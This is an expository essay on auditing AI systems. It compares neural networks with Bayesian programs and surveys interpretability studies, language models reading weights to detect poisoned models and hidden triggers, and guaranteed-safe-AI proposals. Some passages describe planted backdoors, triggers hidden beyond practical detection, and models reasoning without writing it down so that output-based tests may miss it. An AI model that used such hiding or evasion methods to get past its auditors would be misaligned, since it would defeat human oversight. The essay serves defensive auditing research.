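| Simulate data from the fitted program | Possible for a language model, but not for a network that only predicts labels |
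| Change one assumption and recompute | Easy for an input, but changing the loss or architecture means retraining |
| Check the inference engine | Easier, because computing an output is fixed arithmetic, apart from rounding |

### A network for the light sensors

The robot's light-sensor program wrongly assumes that its eight sensors have independent errors. A network for the same task could have 8 inputs, 32 hidden units and 36 outputs, one for each direction of the lamp. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the readings plus a constant, then applies a function such as tanh, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. Each output is a weighted sum of the 32 results plus a constant, and a final step turns the outputs into probabilities. The network has 32 × 9 + 36 × 33 = 1,476 weights, including the constants. Training lowers the cross-entropy on readings taken with the lamp in known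 directions.

The network computes only P(Theta2 | L1, …, L8). It has no distribution for the readings, so it cannot detect a broken sensor as the program can, and it has no rule for a missing reading. Its prior over directions comes from the calibration data. If the lamp stood in front of the robot for half of the calibration, the network will favour the front whenever the readings are ambiguous. An auditor who knows the calibration frequencies can correct this by multiplying each direction's probability by its new frequency, dividing by its calibration frequency, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1.

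In return, the network can learn how the sensors' errors are correlated. For example, suppose a lamp is either on the left or on the right, and two sensors have errors with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.3. Sensor A reads 1 unit higher on average when the lamp is on the left. Sensor B faces away, so its average reading is the same either way. The table shows how a one-unit rise in each reading changes the log-odds of "left", the logarithm of P(left)/P(right).

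| | One unit more from A | One unit more from B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors independent, as the program declares | +1.00 | 0 |
| Errors correlated at 0.3 | +1.10 | −0.33 |

B is useless under independence, but the correlation makes it a crude thermometer. A high reading from B suggests that warmth has raised both sensors' readings, so A's should count for less. Training can find the −0.33 even if nobody thought of temperature. In the earlier example with eight sensors, the program gives a variance of 50 for its combined estimate when the true variance is 155. A network that learned the true spread would assign the lamp's actual direction about 1.6 times as much probability as the program does, as a geometric average, so its cross-entropy would be lower.

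A programmer who discovered the effect could add a temperature variable to the program, which would then be both readable and well calibrated. The network can learn the correction without anyone discovering the effect, but then nobody can find the correction by reading the weights. Reordering the 32 hidden units does not change what the network computes, and neither does flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a tanh unit. About 10⁴⁵ different sets of weights therefore compute the same function, so a single weight has no meaning by itself.

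In one special case, an auditor could still recover the assumption exactly. If the errors are Gaussian, with the same spreads and correlations for every direction, the hidden layer is unnecessary and 324 weights are enough. Write M for the table of expected readings (36 directions by 8 sensors) and C for the covariance matrix, which holds the variances and covariances of the errors. The ideal weights on the readings are then

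W = M × C⁻¹

once the average row has been subtracted from both W and M. An auditor who has measured M can solve this equation for C and read off the correlations. With a hidden layer, no such simple formula exists.

The network's better calibration also depends on having enough data. With two hundred readings, fewer than six per direction, a network with 1,476 weights could fit the data almost perfectly by memorising it. It might then be more overconfident than the program.

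### Tests from the outside

An auditor can test the calibration of both systems in the same way, using readings that neither has used. For each reading, the auditor collects the system's most probable directions until their probabilities add up to 95 percent, then checks whether the lamp's true direction is among them. In the simplified example, the program's 95 percent margin includes the true direction only 73 percent of the time. In an audit of 20 new readings, a system with correct margins would have a 1.6 percent chance of missing four or more times, while the overconfident program would have an 83 percent chance. As with the independence tests, the readings must span the conditions of normal use.

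The auditor can also alter the inputs. If the readings are independent given the direction, the log-odds of any two directions are a sum of separate terms, one per sensor. Raising L1 by a fixed amount must then change the log-odds by the same amount whatever the other seven readings are. If the change varies, the network does not treat the readings as independent. A constant change doesn't prove that it does, because the effects also add in the two-sensor example, where the errors are correlated. The auditor can run a physical version of the test by leaving the lamp in place, warming the room and checking whether the network's answer changes.

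When a program fails such a test, the auditor has only a few possible causes to check: the response curve, the spreads and the 28 deleted conditions. The developer of a neural network that fails will usually collect more data and retrain the network, and the auditor then has to repeat every test.

### Circuits and neurons

Testing a network from the outside shows how it behaves only on the inputs tried. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability aim to explain a network's internal computations well enough to predict its behavior on other inputs. In the method Anthropic (2025) described, researchers first identify features, the interpretable building blocks a model uses, and then trace the circuits through which features combine to produce an output. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, understanding one circuit took a few hours of human effort, even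 for a prompt of only tens of words. At that rate, a thousand prompts would take thousands of hours.

Researchers looked for features because single neurons, the hidden units of a network, seemed unreadable. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers trained a second model, often a sparse autoencoder, to separate a network's activity into cleaner features. This gives an auditor another learned approximation to check. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that descriptions based on neurons can be as sparse as those based on features, and traced circuits directly through the neurons.

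*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates, from preliminary audits of the open-weight language model Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90 percent of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About another 7 percent have two related jobs. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job, for example when a neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew during training to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself".

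Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested descriptions of neurons by using them to make predictions, which is closer to what an audit needs. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and a judge model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire on a given passage. The judge was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text, an easy contrast because random text seldom resembles what a neuron detects. In a harder test, the researchers switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This reversed 73 percent of the recoverable damage.

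The same study switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations it considered, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss when switching off neurons in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of one) fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold, so an auditor would have more to read in a larger model. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises the different objection that the choice of texts used to judge whether neurons are readable matters, because researchers turned to interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

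In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined what each neuron adds to the output, as well as what makes it fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, though an automated description of when it fires does not mention John. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. Even when neurons are readable, then, an auditor usually cannot change a fact by altering one of them, as they could by altering one factor in a product formula.

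Neurons can already help with some audits. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that comparing a model's neurons before and after extra training helped an auditor find behaviours hidden by that training. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

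Researchers are still far from a complete account of a large model. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully decomposing networks into interpretable parts, but has shifted towards work that could improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so tests that look only at a model's outputs may catch less.

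### Several explanations for one behaviour

More than one circuit explanation can correctly predict a network's behaviour. Suppose two hidden units, u and v, each output 1 when a traffic light is red and 0 otherwise, and the car stops if u + v is above 0.5. Either unit alone is enough to explain the stopping. Each explanation is also minimal, because it no longer explains the stopping if its only unit is removed. But an auditor who believed the explanation based on u and switched u off would find that the car still stops.

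Activation patching, a common way to find circuits, gives an incomplete answer here. The researcher runs the network on a clean input and a corrupted one, copies one unit's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, and measures how much of the behaviour returns:

effect of k = score(corrupted input, with unit k restored) − score(corrupted input)

When the clean input is a red light and the corrupted input is a green one, restoring either unit makes the car stop, so both get the full score. To discover that neither is necessary, the researcher must also switch the units off during the clean run, first one at a time and then both together.

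Published studies have had similar problems. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right but not comparable, because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues also warn that the choice of score or corrupted input can change which parts look important, and they cite an argument that several different circuits may match a behaviour equally well.

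Bayesian programs have equivalent decompositions too, but Verma and Pearl's theorem gives the exact conditions under which two graphs imply the same independences. The ambiguity also matters less in a Bayesian program, because the builder has declared one decomposition and the software computes with it. No one declares a decomposition for a neural network, so a circuit explanation is a researcher's hypothesis about how the network computes.

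### Information that the output does not use

An auditor may find the right information inside a network and still be unable to correct its answers. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes a test in which a Qwen model had to recognise hazardous cases. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of internal activations fitted to labelled cases, would score a random hazardous case above a random benign one 98.2 percent of the time (its AUROC). But the model missed 79 of 144 hazards in its answers.

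Intervening on the activations corrected only some of the misses. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to identify 3,695 features associated with hazards, but steering the model with them changed none of its answers. A stronger method corrected 19 of the 79 misses but turned 4 of the 65 correct detections into misses, raising the number detected from 65 to 80 out of 144, or 56 percent.

*Interpretability without actionability* reports a 53-percentage-point gap between the model's internal knowledge and its output. That figure appears to come from subtracting the model's 45 percent detection rate from the AUROC. These are different measures, so the difference means little. The failed corrections are stronger evidence of a gap. A probe shows that information is present somewhere in the network, but the output may depend on something else. In a Bayesian program, the formula shows how every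 declared variable affects the answer.

### Language models that read weights

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, could identify what small networks had been trained to do when given their weights as plain text. If this worked on large networks, an auditor could look for hidden behaviour without running the system. Several groups tested the idea within weeks.

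In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave Astra the weights of two small language models with 190 million parameters each. They had poisoned one to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra had to identify the poisoned model, and could read files but not run code. In harder versions, it compared two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour.

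| What Astra had to identify | Correct | Chance of doing as well by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Adapter that makes a model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| Adapter with a hidden trigger | 30 of 64 | about 73% |

The runs in each row reuse a few models, so the low percentages overstate the evidence. In the first task, Astra noticed that some very rare tokens had trained values in one model and fresh random values in the other. This difference came from the poisoning, probably from the gibberish, which drew on the whole vocabulary, but Astra mistook these tokens for the trigger. It never found the actual keyword or described what the poisoned models do. It also knew that exactly one model was bad and had a clean one for comparison, which an auditor seldom has.

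Goworek and colleagues also trained networks to play three games on a small grid. Astra recovered the layouts, such as the nine holes in a version of Whac-A-Mole. But it mostly missed the rules, and mistook the action that whacks a mole for one the player avoids. The layout is visible in the input layer, where each weight belongs to a known square, and a person can also see it in a simple heatmap.

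*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a similar limit with Claude Opus 5.5 and image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. Claude recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small photographs in ten classes. When Ahmed renumbered the classes, Claude still found the group of outputs for vehicles, but it named the classes in their usual order, and all nine pairs it interpreted were wrong. It also mistook a satellite-image network, which had 99.57 percent accuracy, for a classifier of animal photographs, and called the output for trees "frog".

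Ahmed found no sign that the model traced signals through the middle layers. Most conditions had only one run, and it may be impossible for any reader to follow 125,000 weights by hand in one reply. The renumbering is still a useful control for an auditor, because it separates what a reader finds in the weights from what the reader remembers about famous datasets.

### Audits of clinical networks

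Two further studies planted known faults in small clinical networks, so that every verdict could be scored. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, trained networks, most with 433 weights, to screen radiotherapy requests. A network should send a request to a physicist if any of four rules applies, and otherwise to automated planning. For 12 networks, one rule applied in the training data only when another did, so the network could ignore it, as in a reasoning shortcut. Three others had a shifted threshold, and three had a hidden trigger. Claude Opus 5.5 received the written protocol and the weights but had no tools.

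Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained networks of up to 38,401 weights to predict death after a brain haemorrhage in simulated patients. They planted a relationship in most of the networks, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. For another network, they under-recorded deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took patients home to die. This lowered the group's predicted odds of death by a factor of about five, enough to turn a 30 percent risk into 8 percent. Astra examined the networks with or without access to their weights, and with or without a tool for running calculations.

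| Study and access | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Nusrat and Nusrat: weights, no calculator | Named the broken rule in all 15 networks with a hidden rule or shifted threshold | Found 1 of 3 triggers; cleared only 2 of 5 healthy networks without being forced to answer |
| Nusrat and Nusrat: up to 150 test requests, no weights | Found all 5 hidden rules and shifts it was given | Found 1 of 3 triggers, and described it too broadly |
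| Liu and Yang: weights, no calculator | Recovered the relationship in 12 of 12 runs at 353 weights | At 3,457 weights, recovered the two-value relationship in 1 of 3 runs |
| Liu and Yang: calculator, no weights | Recovered the relationship in 12 of 12 runs and found the biased group in 3 of 3 | No false alarms in 9 control runs |

In Liu and Yang's study, giving the model the network's weights as well as the calculator brought no measurable improvement. The model could learn what it needed by running experiments on the network's predictions. An auditor may therefore be able to check such a network without asking the vendor to disclose the weights, at least when the network is small and the fault has a simple form, as in this study.

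Ordinary programs also did well. Nusrat and Nusrat ran each of the 21 networks in their main test set on about 400,000 requests and compared the decisions with the protocol. This took 0.4 seconds and separated every flawed network from every healthy one. In Liu and Yang's study, a script found the biased group in under a second, but it put the age limit at 70 instead of 65, and its designers knew what kind of group to look for. Astra, which chose its own search and used a calculator, found the right limit.

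Reading the weights was most useful for repairs. In the radiotherapy networks, Opus 5.5 repaired all 16 faults it had found, changing a median of three weights, while ordinary retraining changed nearly all the weights. A physicist could check three changes by hand. But some repairs used weights of 100,000 or more, and all of those failed in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for running networks quickly. Most of the affected networks then sent every request to automated planning, including those that needed a physicist. An auditor therefore has to test a repaired network in the number format it will use.

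Liu and Yang also found that an accurate description of a network can mislead. Three networks trained on resamples of the same simulated patients all showed the same interaction between two laboratory values, although the simulation contained no such interaction. Finding the same pattern in retrained networks therefore does not prove that it exists in the world.

### Kind or cost

Finding out what a neural network does differs from finding out what a Bayesian program does mostly in how much computation it takes. Nusrat and Nusrat point out that formal verification software can prove that a 433-weight network follows an exactly written protocol, or find a request on which the network fails. The computation required grows quickly with the size of the network.

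Some networks are as readable as programs. In the MIT researchers' experiments, Astra wrote the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout, and only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero. Goworek and colleagues had two models independently translate a Breakout network written by Astra into Python, and both versions chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write networks by hand for 13 tasks such as sorting and multiplication. Agents in fresh sessions rebuilt each network from a description of at most 200 words, and every rebuilt network was fully accurate on new examples.

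These networks are readable because their weights implement a plan made beforehand. Without such a plan, readable networks are less accurate. On handwritten digits, the networks Astra wrote averaged 50 percent accuracy, while a trained network of the same size scored 97 percent.

A trained network differs in kind from a Bayesian program because it contains no statement of what its builder assumed. When Liu and Yang first asked Astra to find groups whose predicted risk was out of line with their other characteristics, or to repair such distortions, it declined in 17 of 21 runs. It often replied that the distortion was not identifiable without a reference, which is mathematically correct. After the researchers told it to make its own choices, it declined in none of 24 runs. When given a calculator, it chose to compare each network with a simpler model in which every characteristic has a separate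 effect. That standard was reasonable, but a vendor could reject it because Astra had chosen it. A Bayesian specification supplies the standard, because its builder has already declared which variables may affect the answer and how.

A network is harder to audit when its developer wants to conceal something. Nusrat and Nusrat cite work showing that a developer can hide a trigger so well that nobody could find it in the weights with any practical amount of computation. Better tools would not remove that limit, so even a careful reading of the weights cannot rule out a trigger hidden this way.

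## Whether a very large specification can still be read

An auditor can use a specification as a standard only if people can read it. Most of the programs discussed so far are tiny, but the night watchman program that ends Lebeltel and colleagues' series of robot experiments has 41 variables, which form 41 × 40 / 2 = 820 pairs. For each pair, the specification states either that one variable directly influences the other or that they have no direct link. An auditor who spent a minute on each pair would need about 14 hours.

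The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of variables. A model with 10,000 variables has 49,995,000 pairs. If each variable has at most three direct influences, no more than 30,000 pairs are linked, so the specification leaves over 49.9 million pairs unlinked. At one minute per pair, an auditor could read all the links in 500 hours, but judging the missing links would take more than 800,000 hours, or about 460 years of full-time work.

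In practice, the auditor would check the variables one by one instead of checking every pair. The specification lists up to three influences for each variable, and the auditor asks whether the list leaves anything out. That is 10,000 questions, which a small team could answer in weeks. But each question covers more than 9,900 possible omissions, and the auditor has to think of any missing influence without being prompted.

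Testing this many independences is more practical than reading them. At the usual 5 percent level, tests of 49.9 million true independences would produce about 2.5 million false alarms. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5 percent, the auditor has to raise the threshold for the t statistic from about 2 to a little over 6. For an even chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, the auditor would then need about 400 readings instead of about 43, a small increase for so many tests. However, each reading has to record all 10,000 variables, under conditions as varied as those of real use, and the tests still cannot identify an influence that nobody measured.

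### Modules and repeated parts

Programmers can give the auditor less to read by building a large model from modules. Suppose the 10,000 variables form 100 modules of 100 variables each, and each module shares only five of its variables with the rest of the model. The auditor then has to judge only the pairs inside each module and the pairs of shared variables. If the modules are copies of one template, such as a model of one patient applied to 100 patients, the auditor has to read the template only once.

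| How the 10,000 variables are organised | Pairs to judge |
|---|---|
| No modules | 49,995,000 |
| 100 different modules, each sharing five variables | 618,750 |
| 100 copies of one module, all interacting in the same way | 4,975 |

With different modules, the other 49.4 million pairs depend on the single rule that modules affect one another only through their shared variables. The rule is easy to read, but it may be false. If the modules describe 100 machines in one building, a power surge could disturb unshared variables in all of them at once. Copying adds the assumption that all the cases are alike, and it repeats any mistake in the template 100 times.

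The light-sensor program uses repetition on a small scale. Its 28 missing links between sensors amount to one assumption, that the sensors' errors are independent once the lamp's direction is known. Rules can also repeat over time. A model that tracked 41 variables ten times a second for an hour would have almost 1.5 million variables, but if every step followed the same rules, an auditor would only have to read the rules for one step.

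The night watchman combines behaviours that Lebeltel and colleagues developed in earlier experiments, including simple reactions, sensor fusion, situation recognition and sequences of actions. Because one program can use another's answer as a factor, an auditor can check the nine-variable light-sensor program, with its 36 pairs of variables, separately. But if correlated sensor errors make that program overconfident, a larger program that uses its answer will inherit the false precision, and an auditor who reads only the larger program's text will find no sign of it.

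### Whether labels make a model readable

A specification can be read this way only if its variables mean what their names suggest. Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that the names make explicit models look more readable than they are. In Wentworth's example, the season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make a pavement wet and therefore slippery. Replacing the labels with random strings would not change the computation. The same graph could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, which both affect sleep, which in turn affects the next day's productivity.

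Wentworth takes interpretability to mean connecting a model's internal parts to things in the world. On this view, checking that a node labelled "tree" tracks trees is no easier than checking that a neuron does. Wentworth suggests that people may be lucky deep learning is ahead, because nobody can mistake an unlabelled unit for something they understand.

The inverted digit detector supports this warning, since its outputs had clear names and were always wrong. But labels can still help an auditor. In a hand-built model, "season" may come from a calendar and "sprinkler" from a valve sensor, so an auditor can trace both. Even if a label is doubtful, the auditor knows what to test. Suppose that testing one concept takes 300 labelled images and that an unlabelled node might represent any of 1,000 concepts. Testing them all would take 300,000 labels, compared with 300 for checking one named concept.

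A later commenter on Wentworth's post accepts its main point but calls its title too strong. A probabilistic program with five unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to understand than a neural network that needs 5,000 for the same task, but if the counts are a trillion and a quadrillion, presumably nobody can understand either. The commenter suggests that explicit models usually look readable today because they are small, and that a model of general intelligence in the same style would have billions of unlabelled parts inferred from data.

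### Whether the difficulty comes from the subject

Critics of deep learning often describe neural networks as "giant inscrutable matrices". 1a3orn (2023) replies in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* that the networks are hard to interpret mainly because of what they learn about. People write about everything that exists, might exist or could not exist, so a model trained on all human text has to represent an understanding of the whole world. 1a3orn predicts that any model able to predict text as well as GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, would be hard to interpret at first, whatever its form. Researchers have fully worked out how some small networks compute their answers, which 1a3orn cites as evidence that matrices are not unreadable in themselves.

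Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, makes a similar argument about facts such as "tires are usually black". If programmers wrote all such facts into an AI system by hand, with exceptions for muddy tires and tires of other colours, the source code would be so long as to be practically inscrutable. If they wrote a learning algorithm instead, the algorithm might be short and clear, but people would still have to interpret what it learned. The training procedure for a language model is also fairly short.

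Nobody has built an explicit model that predicts text as well as GPT-4, so 1a3orn's prediction has not been tested directly. The prediction is convincing about size, because a model of everything has to contain a great deal, but size alone does not determine how hard an audit is. A telephone directory is long, but anyone can check one entry without reading the others. An auditor can check one factor of a Bayesian program in much the same way if its variables have known meanings. This is harder in a neural network, which usually spreads a fact over many neurons.

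Some researchers in probabilistic programming are more hopeful about explicit models. The MIT PhD student xuan distinguishes structural interpretability from naming interpretability. A program found by computer search may have meaningless variable names and still have a structure that people understand, because people designed the set of programs to search.

One of xuan's examples is software from 2019 by Saad and colleagues that describes a series of measurements over time. It builds each description from parts that stand for patterns such as a repeating cycle, a straight trend or a sudden change. If 80 of 100 descriptions sampled from the posterior contain a repeating part, a reader can conclude that the series probably repeats, without knowing any variable's name. For naming the variables, xuan expects help from language models, which researchers already use to make deliberately obscured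 code readable. An auditor would then have to test the suggested names, since a plausible name can be wrong.

The Unity game engine, Pixar's image-rendering software RenderMan and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz are xuan's evidence that large explicit models can be both useful and readable. Each may be too complex for one person to understand completely, but people can divide up the work. These are good examples of what teams can write and maintain, but weaker evidence about models that computers learn from data, and xuan acknowledges that computers are only beginning to write such programs. Even in software that people write, a common kind of bug is a variable that no longer matches its name.

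xuan thinks readable models may also be less capable at recognising low-level visual patterns, but not necessarily at learning how objects such as furniture fit together. xuan admits that only a minority of researchers who work on aligning AI with human values share the hope that readable models can remain highly capable.

Another argument for explicit models is that their structure limits what a system can compute. A Bayesian program's inference engine contains no facts about the task, so an auditor can check the engine once and use the result for every specification it runs. The auditor also knows from the start that the program runs a known inference algorithm on a large set of factors. Researchers would make great progress if they discovered this about a neural network, even before they understood the factors.

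This advantage is real at any scale, but it shrinks if the individual factors can be arbitrary functions. One can rewrite any ordinary neural network as a decomposition in which each unit is a variable that depends on the units feeding it. The rewritten version is formally explicit but rules out nothing the network could do. Participants in *The key difference, if any, between Stan and Deep Learning*, a discussion on the Stan users' forum, say that a Bayesian model can be "utterly opaque" if its author gives no thought to readers, although authors can make it understandable and others generally expect them to.

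### Whether people notice mistakes in a model they can read

Both sides of this debate tend to assume that people who understand a model are more likely to notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) tested this in preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a simple model. The researchers varied whether the model used two features or eight, and whether participants could see its weights. The models' predictions were the same, so any difference in participants' answers had to come from what they saw.

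Participants who could see the weights of the two-feature model anticipated its predictions better but did not follow them more closely. When the model made a large mistake, such as overpricing an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, they were less able to correct it than people who saw only the model's output. The researchers suspect information overload.

The participants were members of the public estimating prices, so a professional looking for faults might do better. But the models had at most eight weights, and a specification with thousands of variables would give a reader far more to take in. An auditor can reduce the risk of missing a fault by estimating the answer for a few unusual cases before looking at the model, then comparing those estimates with its predictions. The experiments also distinguish knowing what a model will predict, which is useful in an audit, from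 knowing whether the prediction is right.

### Small models written on demand

If people struggle with one enormous model, a system could write a small one for each question. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, built such a system to study how people reason. They suggest that people select the relevant part of what they know, build a temporary model from it and reason within that model. In symbols,

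P(answer | question, all knowledge) ≈ P(answer | question, relevant knowledge) ≈ P(answer | small model)

A language model does the selecting and writes a probabilistic program, and ordinary Bayesian inference computes the answer.

One of the questions concerns canoe races. Val and Gale lost the first race to Sam and Kay, and in the second race Val and Harper beat Sam and Ness. The system has to estimate how strong Sam is compared with 100 other athletes and how much effort Sam put into the first race. The language model first translates these results and questions into code that refers to quantities, such as strength, that are not yet defined. It then writes out relevant background knowledge in plain language, sketches which quantities depend on which, and finally writes the program that defines the quantities. At each stage it proposes several versions, scores them and uses the best one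 in the next stage.

The finished program can be short because it reuses the same definitions. Suppose six athletes compete in two races, each between two teams of two. A model of these races might need 6 strengths, 8 levels of effort, 8 individual speeds, 4 team speeds and 2 results, or 28 variables in all. But the programmer defines strength, effort, speed and winning only once each, and an auditor could read those definitions in a few minutes.

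Wong and colleagues compared the system with human participants in three experiments. The first used detailed descriptions of tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. The second named the relevant factors but left readers to work out how they were related. For the third, the researchers asked other people to invent facts that would change their predictions about a match, and added these to the descriptions. In all three, the system's answers matched human judgements better than the answers the same language model gave on its own, with or without step-by-step reasoning.

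This is good evidence that the system can bring new considerations into a coherent model, which an ordinary Bayesian program cannot do because its variables are fixed in advance. But a system can match people's judgments and still be wrong. If participants overrate a team after one lucky win, a system that overrates it by the same amount scores well. An auditor would also have to compare the predictions with the results of real matches.

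The intermediate steps are helpful to an auditor, who can check whether the plain-language description, the sketch of dependencies and the program agree with one another. What the language model left out is harder to see. Suppose a team wins 80 percent of its races when its best rower is healthy and 40 percent when that rower is injured, and the rower is injured a quarter of the time. The correct prediction, for someone who doesn't know the rower's condition, is

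0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7

A program that describes healthy races and has no variable for injuries would return 0.8, and every line in it could be correct for healthy races. As with a large specification, the auditor has to notice that the variable is missing, but there is much less text to distract them.

The number of programs can also make it impractical to read them all. If a system answers 1,000 questions a day and each program takes ten minutes to read, checking every program would occupy about 21 people full-time. An auditor would have to read a random sample, plus the programs behind the most important decisions. As with the 300 pedestrian frames, finding no serious errors in a random sample of 300 programs would put an upper bound of about 1 percent on the rate of serious errors. This assumes that the readers notice errors and that nobody has changed the language model since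 the sample was taken. If developers trained the language model on the scores of its own programs, they would also have to guard against likelihood hacking.

### Checking actions against a model of the world

Other researchers want to keep a large explicit model and have computers do most of the checking. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The AI system itself can remain unreadable, because the proof is about its behavior.

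A small invented example shows how the parts fit together. A controller cools a room full of computers, and x is the difference between the actual temperature and the target. The safety specification requires that x stay between −5 and 5 degrees. According to the world model, the controller removes a fifth of the difference each minute, and outside influences add a disturbance w of at most 1 degree in either direction:

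next x = 0.8x + w

The proof takes one line. If x starts within the limits, its largest possible next value is 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5, and by symmetry its smallest is −5, so the temperature can never leave the safe range. But if a heatwave produces a disturbance of 2 degrees, x can reach 0.8 × 5 + 2 = 6. The proof is still mathematically valid, but it wrongly assumes that disturbances in the room never exceed 1 degree.

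The main objection to the approach is that a model detailed enough to cover everything an AI system might affect could be too large for people to check, for the reason Byrnes gives about tires. A smaller model might omit whatever causes the harm. Even if each of the 49.9 million missing links in the 10,000-variable model had only a one-in-a-million chance of being a mistake, about 50 would be mistakes. Most might be harmless, but the proof would not show which.

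Supporters reply that the world model only has to cover one task and can allow for ignorance. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British research programme, calls for modelling languages that can express uncertainty without exact probabilities. In the cooling example, an engineer could allow for disturbances of up to 2 degrees. The guaranteed range would then grow to 10 degrees in each direction, since 0.8 × 10 + 2 = 10. The controller would fail the original specification, and the engineer would need a stronger controller.

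Ammann also proposes to monitor the system in use and check what happens against the world model. A recorded disturbance of 1.4 degrees would show that the declared limit of 1 was wrong, and a backup controller could take over. This second defence is useful, but it may come too late. If x was already 5, that disturbance would have pushed it to 5.4, outside the safe range, before the backup could act.

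Neither measure removes the need for people to read the assumptions, and Ammann does not claim otherwise. According to the plan, as computers take over the search for proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people must audit these carefully. Part of the programme therefore develops tools that look for hidden assumptions, unusual cases and counterexamples. If these tools direct readers to the few lines most likely to be wrong, they could address the weakness that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found.

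### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The programme belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", systems that verify its actions first.

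ARIA has since changed the plan. In late 2025 it cancelled a planned research effort to train specialised AI for the programme and moved the £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, although existing projects continued. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

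ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now focuses first on cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027. A first call for cybersecurity projects was open until 1 July 2026. According to the programme's funding page, applicants can now apply at any time while the call is open, and ARIA reviews applications every quarter. It expects to fund only a few projects this way.

Software is a good place to start because people designed the machines that the model has to describe. Ammann also cites a precedent, an American defence research programme in which formally verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, among them a helicopter. Such proofs used to take too much human labour to be practical for large systems, but Ammann expects AI to change that.

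Success in cybersecurity would be strong evidence that computers can produce and check very large proofs, but weaker evidence that people can validate a large model of the physical or social world, which is what the objection concerns. ARIA says it made the change because AI is progressing quickly and results are needed sooner, so the change does not show that such models are impractical.

ARIA reports that the team on an earlier project to model the supply of medicines interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of models of supply-chain processes. Interviews can reveal variables that an outsider would miss. To check whether the models are right, an auditor would also need records of real deliveries, including some from periods when the supply chain failed.
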